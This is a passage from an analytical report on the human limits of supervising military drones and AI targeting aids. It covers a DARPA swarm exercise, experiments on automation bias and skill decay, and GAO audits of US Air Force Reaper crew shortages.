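Some of the vehicles were simulated. The team collected data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, it spent the first four in a hotel conference room and used only simulated vehicles. For the shifts at the site with a single commander, it planned to use between 27 and 118 real vehicles, and it often added simulated ones, which looked almost the same in the headset. On 16 November, when DARPA's invited guests came to watch, 91 real vehicles were available, and one commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. By the end of the shift the commander had deployed 103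 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated.

Those 103 vehicles were not all moving at the same time. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the mock enemy put many vehicles out of action early. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated. Simulated vehicles could not block each other's paths as the real ones did. The largest swarm, of 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders, who divided the site between them and deployed 110 vehicles.

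### How hard the commanders worked

To measure workload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined the readings into a workload score. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

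Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in nearly 17 hours. None was in the underload range, so the commanders had the opposite problem from Mackworth's observers. The exercise therefore can't show how well someone would watch a swarm that rarely needed attention.

Some periods were harder than the average suggests. While the guests were watching on 16 November, 16% of the scores showed overload. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes without a break while trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. The longest episode lasted four and a quarter minutes on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles.

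The number of vehicles explains little of the overload. The other commander's scores showed overload 9.5% of the time in one of the hotel shifts, with 26 simulated vehicles, but only 0.5% of the time on 14 November, with more than 80 real vehicles at the site. The commanders complained about having to deal with vehicles one at a time. One of them felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not distinguish which vehicles were safe to launch. It would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point the position data was at least half a minute out of date, and the same commander recalled, "We were flying blind." In terms of the fan-out formula, interaction time rose sharply when the commander could no longer leave the details to the software.

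The 3% figure is also imprecise. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team did not measure visual workload, although one commander rated it the largest part of the job. Adams and colleagues instead used an average from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft, and they did the same for speech in several shifts. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress also seems to have raised the physical part of the score. The true figure could be higher or lower, but even data this rough would probably have revealed a commander who was overloaded most of the time.

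### Counting the rest of the crew

IEEE Spectrum's report that people could manage such a swarm "single-handedly" is misleading, because although one person could command it through the headset, the mission needed a crew. Other team members laid out the vehicles, changed batteries during the mission and stood in the field as safety spotters. One set up the dispatcher in a separate area. Another walked through the launch zone with a device that revived drones the mock enemy had put out of action, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. The commander didn't choose all the tactics, because one team member's job was to say which plans and tactics to issue.

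Adams and colleagues disclose all this, and their claim is about one person's workload. A force estimating its staffing from the exercise would have to add the other posts, then multiply by the crew ratio, and also allow for the extra work of coordination. Both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload, and when they shared the largest swarm, one found the work easier and the other harder.

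A manufacturer could truthfully claim that one operator controls a Ukrainian drone swarm even if the rest of the crew had more work, so the count should again include the whole crew. In the FPV crews that CSIS describes, software that let one pilot fly five drones would free four pilots, but the engineer would have five payloads to prepare and the commander would have up to five attacks to consider.

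The pilot of a fighter with several uncrewed wingmen may have fewer vehicles to direct than the OFFSET commanders did, but must also fly an aircraft. The commanders worked in a room on the ground, with colleagues nearby, and were not under fire. Their results therefore probably overstate what a pilot could do in combat.

### Directing vehicles and judging targets

An operator can send twenty drones to search a street with one decision. If the drones then propose twenty attacks, a person who must judge each one has twenty decisions to make, and may need to study a different picture for each. Better software can keep making it easier to direct the drones, but the work of judging attacks grows with the number of proposals unless people spend less time on each.

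OFFSET measured the first job. Printed square codes stood in for hostile fighters, non-combatants and bombs, and the vehicles' cameras could read them easily. The software looked up each code in a table and showed the commander the matching icon, so no one had to judge whether a person was armed. A vehicle dealt with a hostile code by exchanging Bluetooth signals with it.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the software would make more mistakes if it had to recognise real objects, and that this could raise the commander's workload. Live video would let the commander look at the objects, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no connection.

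The simulation by Cummings and Mitchell came closer to the use of force, since in some versions the operator armed and fired the weapons. But each drone set off with its targets already assigned, and the software unlocked the weapons only when the drone was in the right place at the right time and the rules of engagement allowed it. The difficult part was keeping four drones on schedule as threats moved and deadlines approached. Operators could also ask for a later deadline when too much was due at once, and they usually got it if they asked early enough, which they could not expect from an enemy.

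A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how different directing vehicles can be from judging the attacks they propose. Suppose each of 100 vehicles proposes one attack every half hour, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking every proposal would take 50 minutes of work per half hour. An operator who stays within the 70% limit on busy time could do only 42 checks in that period. One person could therefore judge attacks for at most 42 vehicles, with no time left to direct any of them. The real limit would be lower whenever several proposals arrived together.

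Of the experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, the one by Dunlap and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about judgement. Their software proposed plans for combat drones, including which targets to attack, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit a different one. Dunlap and colleagues tried four, six and eight drones per operator and limited the final design to four. In one experiment, the operators got used to proposals that were usually right and began to accept them automatically. They destroyed more things that were not targets when they had more automation.

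## Experiments on training, trust in machines and loss of skill

The operators who accepted Dunlap's proposals automatically were showing automation bias, and training is the obvious remedy to try. Researchers test such remedies by setting a task with a known right answer, having the software recommend a wrong one at chosen moments, and counting how often people accept it. Without these deliberate errors, researchers can't easily tell a careful operator from a passive one, because both accept nearly everything a good system recommends.

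People who rely on a machine's advice can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they act on bad advice, as when an analyst reports a lorry as a rocket launcher because the software marked it as one. In an error of omission, they miss something because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst overlooks a rocket launcher that the software did not mark.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an early experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of whom flew with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students' response rate was far lower than that of the students who used only the flight instruments. An imperfect aid can therefore make people worse at noticing problems than having no aid.

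### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

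In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them. Horowitz and Kahn randomised the type of team member, its described training status and whether its advice was right. This produced eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

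The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to be overconfident. The results fit that pattern. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make soldiers more willing to follow a machine without making them better at judging it.

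This curve is limited evidence for that conclusion, however. Nobody was taught about AI, so the experiment compares people who already differed in many ways. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there are few people at the experienced end of the curve. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

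People who were better at the task were also less ready to defer to the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. If this holds for operators, teaching them to recognise aircraft may protect them from bad advice as much as teaching them about AI does.

### The same test at West Point

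In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

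The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. This description made little difference to the matched public sample. Trusting tested advisers more is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers made the "tested" advisers wrong as often as the others.

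The West Point cadets may have done better than the public for reasons other than the teaching they receive about AI. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. They all attended one selective American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences but acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. The cadets were also students, not serving officers or experienced operators.

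Rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. They report that cadets in the experiment rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

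Those two figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, about four in nine of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 advised rounds, and the analysis has 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the analysis has 1,592. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the participant was right from the start and the AI agreed. Counting these unchanged answers as rejections would exaggerate algorithm aversion in both groups. The exaggeration would be greater for the cadets, who were probably right more often, and so might hide a real difference between them and the public.

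### Warning people or letting the machine fail

It takes a few minutes to tell people that a system can make mistakes, and longer to let them practise with one that does. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two methods with 24 engineering students (one later excluded) who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system.

An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students, who had two smaller tasks to do at the same time, could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout practice for half of the students.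 For the others it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters told them which faults they had detected.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been given the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. With about ten people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

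Three faults later the aid missed another one, and this time the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had now seen the aid fail, and only 22% of them missed the fault. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 showed that the first failure operators see with a real weapon may do harm, so it is better for them to see one in training first.

Practising with missed alarms did not help the students reject false diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to prove the diagnosis wrong, but about a fifth had. A rule that operators must open the evidence before they approve a target would not help people like this fifth, who needed to be better at interpreting what they saw.

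An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Trainees who encountered false diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

A course should therefore include examples of the software failing at each of its tasks. Trainees on a target-recognition system, for example, would need to see it label a lorry as a launcher and also miss a real launcher. If they saw only false alarms, they might learn to question what the software marks but still trust it about what it leaves unmarked. Bahner and colleagues tested their students in the same session as the practice, so their experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

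Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, reviewed the field with Raja Parasuraman in 2010. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, finds automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concludes that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this, because exposure to failures reduced errors without eliminating them. The review also concludes that complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A force that trains its operators well may therefore lose some of the benefit if it then gives each of them more systems to watch.

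### Skills that fade without use

To overrule a machine, an operator has to be able to do at least part of its job. If, as Bainbridge argued, automation takes away the practice that maintains this ability, it matters how quickly the ability fades. Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler case, in which people learn a skill and then don't use it at all.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. The loss was 0.01 immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people did at the end of the course.

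How much skill people lost depended on the task. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments, lasted better than tasks invented for a laboratory. People also kept their speed better than their accuracy. If that is true of operators, someone who returns after several months away might approve targets as quickly as before but make more mistakes, and a commander would probably notice the speed before the mistakes.

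A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results on skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to flying a drone than to reading an image. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If those averages applied to the soldiers of the Army's disbanded drone battalion, those who returned to ordinary infantry work would lose half their gain in accuracy in little more than six months.

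It is harder to say how fast an operator would lose the ability to judge a target. The work is cognitive and depends on accuracy, which suggests rapid loss, but it is also a natural task, which suggests slow loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, leaves the question open because it links greater mental demands to greater loss but finds only modest loss for complex tasks.

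The best protection against losing a skill seems to be overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first reaching the required standard. Arthur and colleagues describe it as apparently the most important single influence on how well people retain a skill. They cite a study in which people who did more of this extra practice at taking apart and reassembling a machine gun lost less of the skill. A school that needs to graduate more people can easily cut the extra practice. Its new operators could then all pass the same final test as earlier classes but lose their skill sooner.

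These averages come mostly from laboratories, which produced 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed. The people studied did not practise at all, whereas the supervisor of an automated system still sees the task every day. Watching the task may preserve some of the skill, or it may encourage the habit of waiting for the machine.

### Doctors without their software

A 2025 study of colonoscopy comes closer to the supervisor's situation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who used the software performed when it was not running.

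The researchers used records from four Polish centres that had introduced the software into routine practice, and looked only at examinations done without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

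This was an observational study with no randomisation and no group of doctors who never got the software. Detection might have fallen for other reasons, such as the season or a change in the patients. In particular, once the software was available, patients examined without it may have differed from those examined with it. *Augmentation or erosion* calls the result an early signal.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and paid less attention when the software was off. Lost skill needs retraining, while a habit of waiting might disappear after a few sessions without the software. Three months of data cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the decline would have continued.

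### From the laboratory to an operations room

None of these studies tested people who supervise military AI in operations. The cadets, who were not yet officers, did the aircraft task much better than the public, although Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the public would perform differently from the military staff who do such work. It may be just as unsafe to assume that a tired crew in its third month of war would perform like cadets taking a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus.

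Real operators could do worse than the people in these experiments. Ten rounds are too few for anyone to get used to software that is almost always right. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. An enemy also tries to deceive the software and the operator, a problem that does not arise in detecting adenomas.

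But operators could also do better than the people in the experiments, because they know their equipment and the area they are watching. Earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite also suggests that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Since some differences could make operators do worse and others could make them do better, the laboratory percentages can't be used as an upper or lower limit for a military unit. The finding most likely to apply to military units is that people guard against the kinds of failure they have encountered, because it doesn't depend on a particular error rate.

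### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood argues that training should begin before the system is finished. He compares military AI to a combat dog, whose handler can't see into its mind but has worked with it throughout its training and has a feel for when it may misbehave. Wood argues that operators should likewise be present while developers train an AI system. They would learn what data it is trained on, see what mistakes it makes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or break it themselves.

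The handler would then go with the system into the field, refuse to use it where it seemed too dangerous, and be responsible for what it did. After a mission, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood thinks this familiarity would give operators better "gut feelings", which they could act on when there was no time to study an explanation.

This argument is philosophical, and Wood calls his account of how it would work a sketch. The failure experiments support part of it, since an operator who tries to break a system will see it fail. They also suggest a limit, because the students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. The part about gut feelings is even less certain. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not help an animal's owner predict what it will do, and the same could be true of an operator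 and a machine.

The comparison with dogs also fails because a dog works with one handler or a few, while the same software may run on thousands of drones, most of whose operators could not have been there when developers trained it. Wood recognises that a single fault could spread across many machines, which makes the handler's job more important but does not provide more handlers. An update could also make an operator's knowledge of the old version's weaknesses obsolete. Units and schools are already short of the experienced people who would be most useful to developers. It might be more practical to send developers a few of these people and use the failures they discover to train everyone else.

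Another risk is that operators become attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests pairing the operator with the software rather than the vehicle, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the partner.

To test the proposal, researchers could randomly assign serving operators to three courses of equal length. One group would receive ordinary instruction and a warning that the system can err. Another would practise with planted failures, and the third would work with developers to try to break the system. All three groups would then use the system for several weeks while it made occasional mistakes, some familiar from training and some new. The researchers would need to count both the correct recommendations that people rejected and the wrong ones they accepted, because otherwise a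 course that taught people to reject everything would look like a success.

The trial should also include a software update halfway through, to see whether the handlers are still familiar with the system afterwards. Testing the operators without the software at the start, at the end and six months later would show whether their own skill had faded.

The trial would need about 600 people, 200 for each of the three courses, if each person meets one planted error. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 20% of operators follow the error after ordinary instruction and 10% do after the handler course. Planting more errors per person would reduce the number of people needed, but would also teach operators to expect errors.

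## Personnel audits: US Air Force drone crews

The longest official record of an operator shortage comes from the US Air Force. From about 2007, it struggled to find enough crews for its Predator and Reaper drones, which are large remotely piloted aircraft flown from ground stations. Most of the crews work at bases in the United States, so the Air Force lost them mainly through departure and reassignment, not death or injury. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a series of reports on the shortage. These reports give real values for several quantities that had only invented values in the theory section.

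### Ten pilots for one patrol

A Reaper drone has a crew of two, an officer who flies it and an enlisted sensor operator who controls its cameras. Commanders request these aircraft in units called "combat air patrols". Each patrol keeps one aircraft in the air almost around the clock, including the flight to and from the area it watches. According to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), one patrol takes about four aircraft, three overseas and one at home for training. A crew near the overseas runway handles take-off and landing, and crews in the United States fly the rest of the mission by satellite.

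In 2008 the Air Force set the crew ratio at ten pilots for each patrol. If they share the flying equally, each spends about 17 hours a week at the controls. They also attend briefings, do paperwork, train and take leave. The study behind the ratio left out some of the work, including take-offs and landings, flight-safety evaluations and support for the commander. Headquarters officials told GAO that ten was probably too few.

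In practice, squadrons had 7 to 8.5 pilots per patrol, and sometimes only six. With six, each pilot flies 28 hours a week and still has the same amount of other work. By January 2015, pilots were on average flying six days in a row and working 13 to 14 hours a day, according to a statement by the Air Force secretary in GAO's *Unmanned Aerial System Training* (2015).

The Air Force calculated that it needed at least 1,600 pilots to sustain 65 patrols, or about 25 per patrol. The squadrons' crew ratio of ten pilots per patrol accounts for 650 of them. The others include commanders, instructors and headquarters staff, although GAO identifies fewer than 300 training and staff posts and does not itemise the rest. These figures exclude the sensor operators, mechanics and intelligence analysts who also support a patrol.

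### Instructors sent back to the squadrons

The number of patrols rose from 10 in fiscal year 2006 to 28 in 2008 and 57 in 2012. Training a new pilot took about ten months, so the Air Force first found crews elsewhere. It borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft and then kept them indefinitely, mobilised part-time pilots from the Air National Guard and the Reserve, and put off opening an advanced weapons school. In 2011 it also moved instructors from its training unit to operational squadrons, so the unit could take fewer students.

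The Air Force sometimes tried to refuse requests for more patrols because the extra patrols would push crew ratios too low. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between commanders and the services, overruled some of the refusals. GAO recommended a minimum crew ratio so that the Air Force would know when it was taking unacceptable risks, and the Air Force agreed to set one.

This history complicates the claim that operators are the binding constraint. For several years the Air Force was short of pilots but still flew more patrols every year, by making its crews work longer and taking people from the school. The shortage limited future output much more than current output, as in the theory section's example of instructors sent back to operations.

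The Air Force stopped adding patrols in 2012 to restaff the school, but it resumed expanding towards 65 the next year. In March 2015 the training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where most active-duty pilots learn to fly the Reaper, had 63% of their planned staff. The general in charge of Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main combat organisation, had written three months earlier that "pilot production has been decimated". A headquarters official told GAO that the lack of instructors was a key reason for the shortage of pilots across the service.

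Qualified pilots also missed training. The same general wrote that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" (regular practice that keeps up a qualified pilot's skills) since 2007. GAO reviewed fiscal year 2014 training records from seven units. Pilots had to train for seven kinds of mission, and on average only 35% completed the training for all of them. At least 91% completed it for surveillance, which they did every day, but only 26% for air interdiction (attacking enemy forces before they can be used).

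These seven units may not represent the rest of the force. Some of the training was missing because a commander responsible for three of them, short of pilots, had openly dropped the requirement for four of the missions. Even so, a pilot could fly combat missions for years and become very good at surveillance while losing practice at nearly everything else, and a count of qualified pilots would not show this.

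The Air Force gave its drone crews some relief by flying fewer patrols. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) describes a reduction made to ease their workload and counts 60 patrols in 2015, while the earlier audit counts 65 in 2013. The size of the cut is approximate because the two audits count patrols differently (for 2008, one has 28 and the other 33). A cut from 65 patrols to 60 would raise a ratio of eight pilots per patrol to about 8.7 without any new pilots.

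### Counting the vacancies

The table shows how many authorised posts (those Congress has funded) the Air Force had filled. The figures come from GAO's 2020 audit and cover active-duty Predator and Reaper crews and their instructors at Holloman.

| Job | Date | Authorised | Filled | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 78% |
| Pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 80% |
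| Sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 72% |
| Pilot instructors | March 2017 | 147 | 137 | 93% |
| Pilot instructors | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 75% |
| Sensor operator instructors | November 2016 | 141 | 128 | 91% |
| Sensor operator instructors | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 58% |

The number of pilots grew by 45% in four years, but authorised posts grew by 41%, so the gap between them hardly narrowed. The gap for sensor operators widened from less than 10% in fiscal year 2016 to 28% in 2019.

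Part of the increase in posts came from a policy to give drone crews time to recover. Crews that deploy overseas can rest when they return, but drone crews fought from home and had no such break. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, under which a unit would alternate between periods of combat and periods of training and leave. The policy required a new wing, which needed more people. The 2019 vacancies were counted against a higher staffing target than the 2015 vacancies, so a similar vacancy percentage does not necessarily mean that crews were as overworked as before.

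The Air Force was also slow to work out how many pilots it needed. It had promised GAO an updated crew ratio by February 2015, but more than a year later it had not updated its requirements, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2016).

### A career of their own

Until 2010 every Air Force drone pilot came from crewed aircraft, and many expected to return to them. Officials told GAO that commanders of crewed squadrons chose whom to send and generally sent their less skilled pilots. Drone pilots had below-average promotion rates on 20 of 24 boards between 2006 and 2013. The Air Force blamed this mostly on the quality of the officers it had assigned and on their lack of further education, but it never tested whether the job held them back.

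In 2010 the Air Force created a separate career for people who would fly only drones. The first stage of their training cost about $65,000 per person, compared with $557,000 for the pilot of a crewed aircraft. Recruiting was harder than training, and in fiscal year 2013 the Air Force got only 110 of the 179 new drone pilots it wanted. This was partly because some in the service looked down on flying from the ground and secrecy made it hard to tell recruits what the work involved.

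The career field eventually replaced the borrowed pilots. Its members made up 18% of the Air Force's drone pilots in December 2013 and 64% six years later, when they numbered 1,127. Temporary pilots from crewed aircraft still filled 37% of posts in March 2016, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), but the Air Force had stopped using them by 2024. The Air Force's experience suggests that if the Army follows Ziller's advice and creates careers for its own drone specialists, the benefits could take many years to arrive.

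The Air Force was reluctant to use enlisted pilots, although the Army and Marine Corps already did. In November 2013 its chief of staff decided that they were unnecessary, and the service argued that an officer's rank suited the responsibility. It later let enlisted people fly the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, but as of 2020 Reaper pilots were still officers, so the change probably did little for the attack squadrons, where most of the vacancies were. The Air Force also hired private contractors to fly some drones, without first comparing the cost of the alternatives.

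### Paying people to stay

In January 2015 the Air Force more than doubled the monthly incentive pay of drone pilots nearing the end of their six-year commitment, to $1,500. It also offered retention bonuses, which rose from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. About 55% of eligible pilots accepted a bonus in fiscal year 2016, and between 60% and 64% did in each of the next three years.

The average combines two groups of pilots with different trends. Among those who had previously flown crewed aircraft, acceptance of the bonus rose from 55% to 75% over these four years. Among the specialists, around whom the Air Force was building its future force, it reached 63% in 2017 and then fell to 53% in 2019. Some pilots may decline the bonus to keep their options open but stay anyway, so these percentages probably understate how many remained.

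Sensor operators are a better test because GAO reports how many actually reenlisted. In fiscal year 2017, 35 of the 84 who had reached the end of their first enlistment did so (42%). The Air Force then introduced extra pay and, later, bonuses. In fiscal year 2019, as of May, 77 of 120 had reenlisted (64%). The increase is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and other improvements in the same years may have helped. Contractors were still offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year, and senior operators in GAO's discussion groups said the bonuses were too small to affect their decision.

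Air Combat Command assumed that it would have to replace about 30% of its drone pilots every year, or about 3% a month. That is well below the 8% a month in the invented force, but it would still mean finding nearly 400 pilots a year to keep the 1,320 posts of September 2019 filled. The 30% is a planning assumption, and the Air Force did not directly measure how many drone pilots it kept.

### A school with the wrong number of posts

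A 2015 plan promised to fill every instructor post at the drone school. The Air Force came close in late 2016 and early 2017, but the table shows the gains didn't last. A training official told GAO that the cause was a cycle. When experienced people leave the squadrons, fewer are available to teach. The remaining instructors have more work, some leave too, and the school sends fewer graduates to the squadrons.

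The Air Force had calculated the number of instructor posts in 2009 for a 49-day course, but by July 2019 the course took 83 days. Even with every post filled, Air Force instructors could have done only 47% of the teaching. They did 27%, contractors did 53%, and the remaining 20% was not done.

The Air Force responded by suspending about 15% of the course from June 2019. Of 25 new instructors due to arrive for the August 2019 session, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in a squadron, so the school had to train them before they could teach some of the classes. During that training each of them still filled an instructor post, so the staffing figures understated the shortage.

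### What exhaustion explains

Researchers at the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed drone crews while patrols were increasing. In a 2011 report, Joseph Ouma, Wayne Chappelle and Amber Salinas found that the most common sources of stress included long hours, too few staff, changing shifts, remote bases and uncomfortable workstations. Citing the school's 2011 and 2013 studies, GAO reported that more than 57% of respondents worked over 50 hours a week and over half said shift work caused them a moderate to large amount of stress. The main recommendation was to increase staffing. Officials in the headquarters personnel and operations departments said they had not heard of the studies until GAO asked about them.

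GAO does not say how many people answered or declined the survey, so these percentages are hard to interpret. The most exhausted crew members may have had no time to respond, or they may have been the most eager to complain. People may also hide their fatigue. In a later audit, a health official at one base told GAO that crew members often misreport how much rest they get, and members of one discussion group agreed. They did not want to be taken off the schedule and leave their colleagues with more work. A shortage of operators may therefore make it harder for an organisation to learn how tired they are.

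Drone crews also watched people die, and participants in 13 of the 14 discussion groups that GAO held in 2019 said that seeing or causing violence had harmful psychological effects. One participant said that an F-16 pilot drops a bomb and leaves, while a drone crew may watch the target for 20 hours and then examine the bodies. Because GAO counted groups rather than individuals, its results don't show what share of crew members were distressed. A 2018 study by Chappelle and colleagues of emotional reactions to killing found that physical distance did not protect crews from being affected, but GAO warns that the sample may not represent all crews.

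Several base commanders told GAO that exhaustion drove people to leave, which seems plausible. But the surveys that GAO describes asked people about their working lives at one time and did not follow them to see whether the most exhausted left first. In exit interviews, people asked for more deployments, exercises and chances to develop their careers, which suggests they had other motives too. Sensor operators could also earn much more elsewhere. Some of those who wanted a break from combat joined the Air National Guard, which also flies Reapers, so the country did not lose everyone who left the active-duty force.

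In 2015 Air Combat Command began to address the complaints with more than 140 initiatives. Three years later the Air Force told Congress that 57% were complete. GAO found that "complete" could mean that the office in charge had passed the task to another office. The initiatives counted as complete included creating a new Reaper wing, which did not yet exist, and rotating shifts every four to six months, although the squadrons GAO visited still rotated them every five to eight weeks.

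### Whether short crews made worse decisions

According to an Air Force instruction, too low a crew ratio reduces combat capability and harms flight safety. The GAO audits document the low ratios in detail but do not measure these effects or compare how often fully staffed and understaffed squadrons misidentified a target, missed one or called off an attack in time. The closest evidence they contain is one unit commander's remark to GAO that the battlefield commanders his unit supported had said his pilots needed more training.

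The Air Force could have made such a comparison, since squadrons' crew ratios varied between 6 and 8.5. It would have had to account for ratios falling when demand rose, because crews were probably handling more difficult situations at those times and might have made more mistakes even with full staffing.

There is slightly more evidence about results in the Army. A 2015 review found that the Army's drones had a higher mishap rate than its other aircraft, and officials told GAO that a lack of training had contributed. In fiscal year 2014, 61 of the 65 home-based units that flew the Shadow, a medium-sized surveillance drone, fell short of the lowest acceptable level of training. They flew an average of 150 hours, and the minimum was 340. Of the 13 deployed units, 11 reached the top level of training.

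The Army's problem was less a shortage of operators than a lack of time for them to practise. Shadow pilots in all of GAO's discussion groups said they spent much of their time on other duties, such as mowing lawns, cleaning and standing guard. Hiring more pilots would not have helped much unless commanders also gave them time to fly. However, the link between training and mishaps is the officials' own judgement, and drones may crash more often than crewed aircraft for unrelated reasons.

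### How the shortage ended

According to the Air Force's count, it no longer has a shortage of drone pilots. It has had more drone pilots than authorised posts since 2022, and in May 2024 it had 115 for every 100 posts, according to updates that GAO added to its 2017 report. The Air Force had put its combat-to-dwell policy in place by June 2024. Special operations crews had begun to alternate six months of operations with a year away from them, and Air Combat Command planned to start a cycle of six months on and six months off in October 2025. The Air Force had also recalculated how many instructors it needed at Holloman.

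Officials told GAO that they could introduce the rest policy because of high retention and reduced requirements. High retention would suggest that bonuses, better conditions and the new career field worked, while reduced requirements would mean that the Air Force had partly solved the shortage by needing fewer pilots. For example, if the number of posts had fallen from 1,652 to 1,148, the 1,320 pilots of September 2019 would have filled 115% of them, even if the reforms had not led anyone to join or stay. The updates give the percentage for 2024 but not the number of pilots or posts, so they do not show how much each factor contributed.

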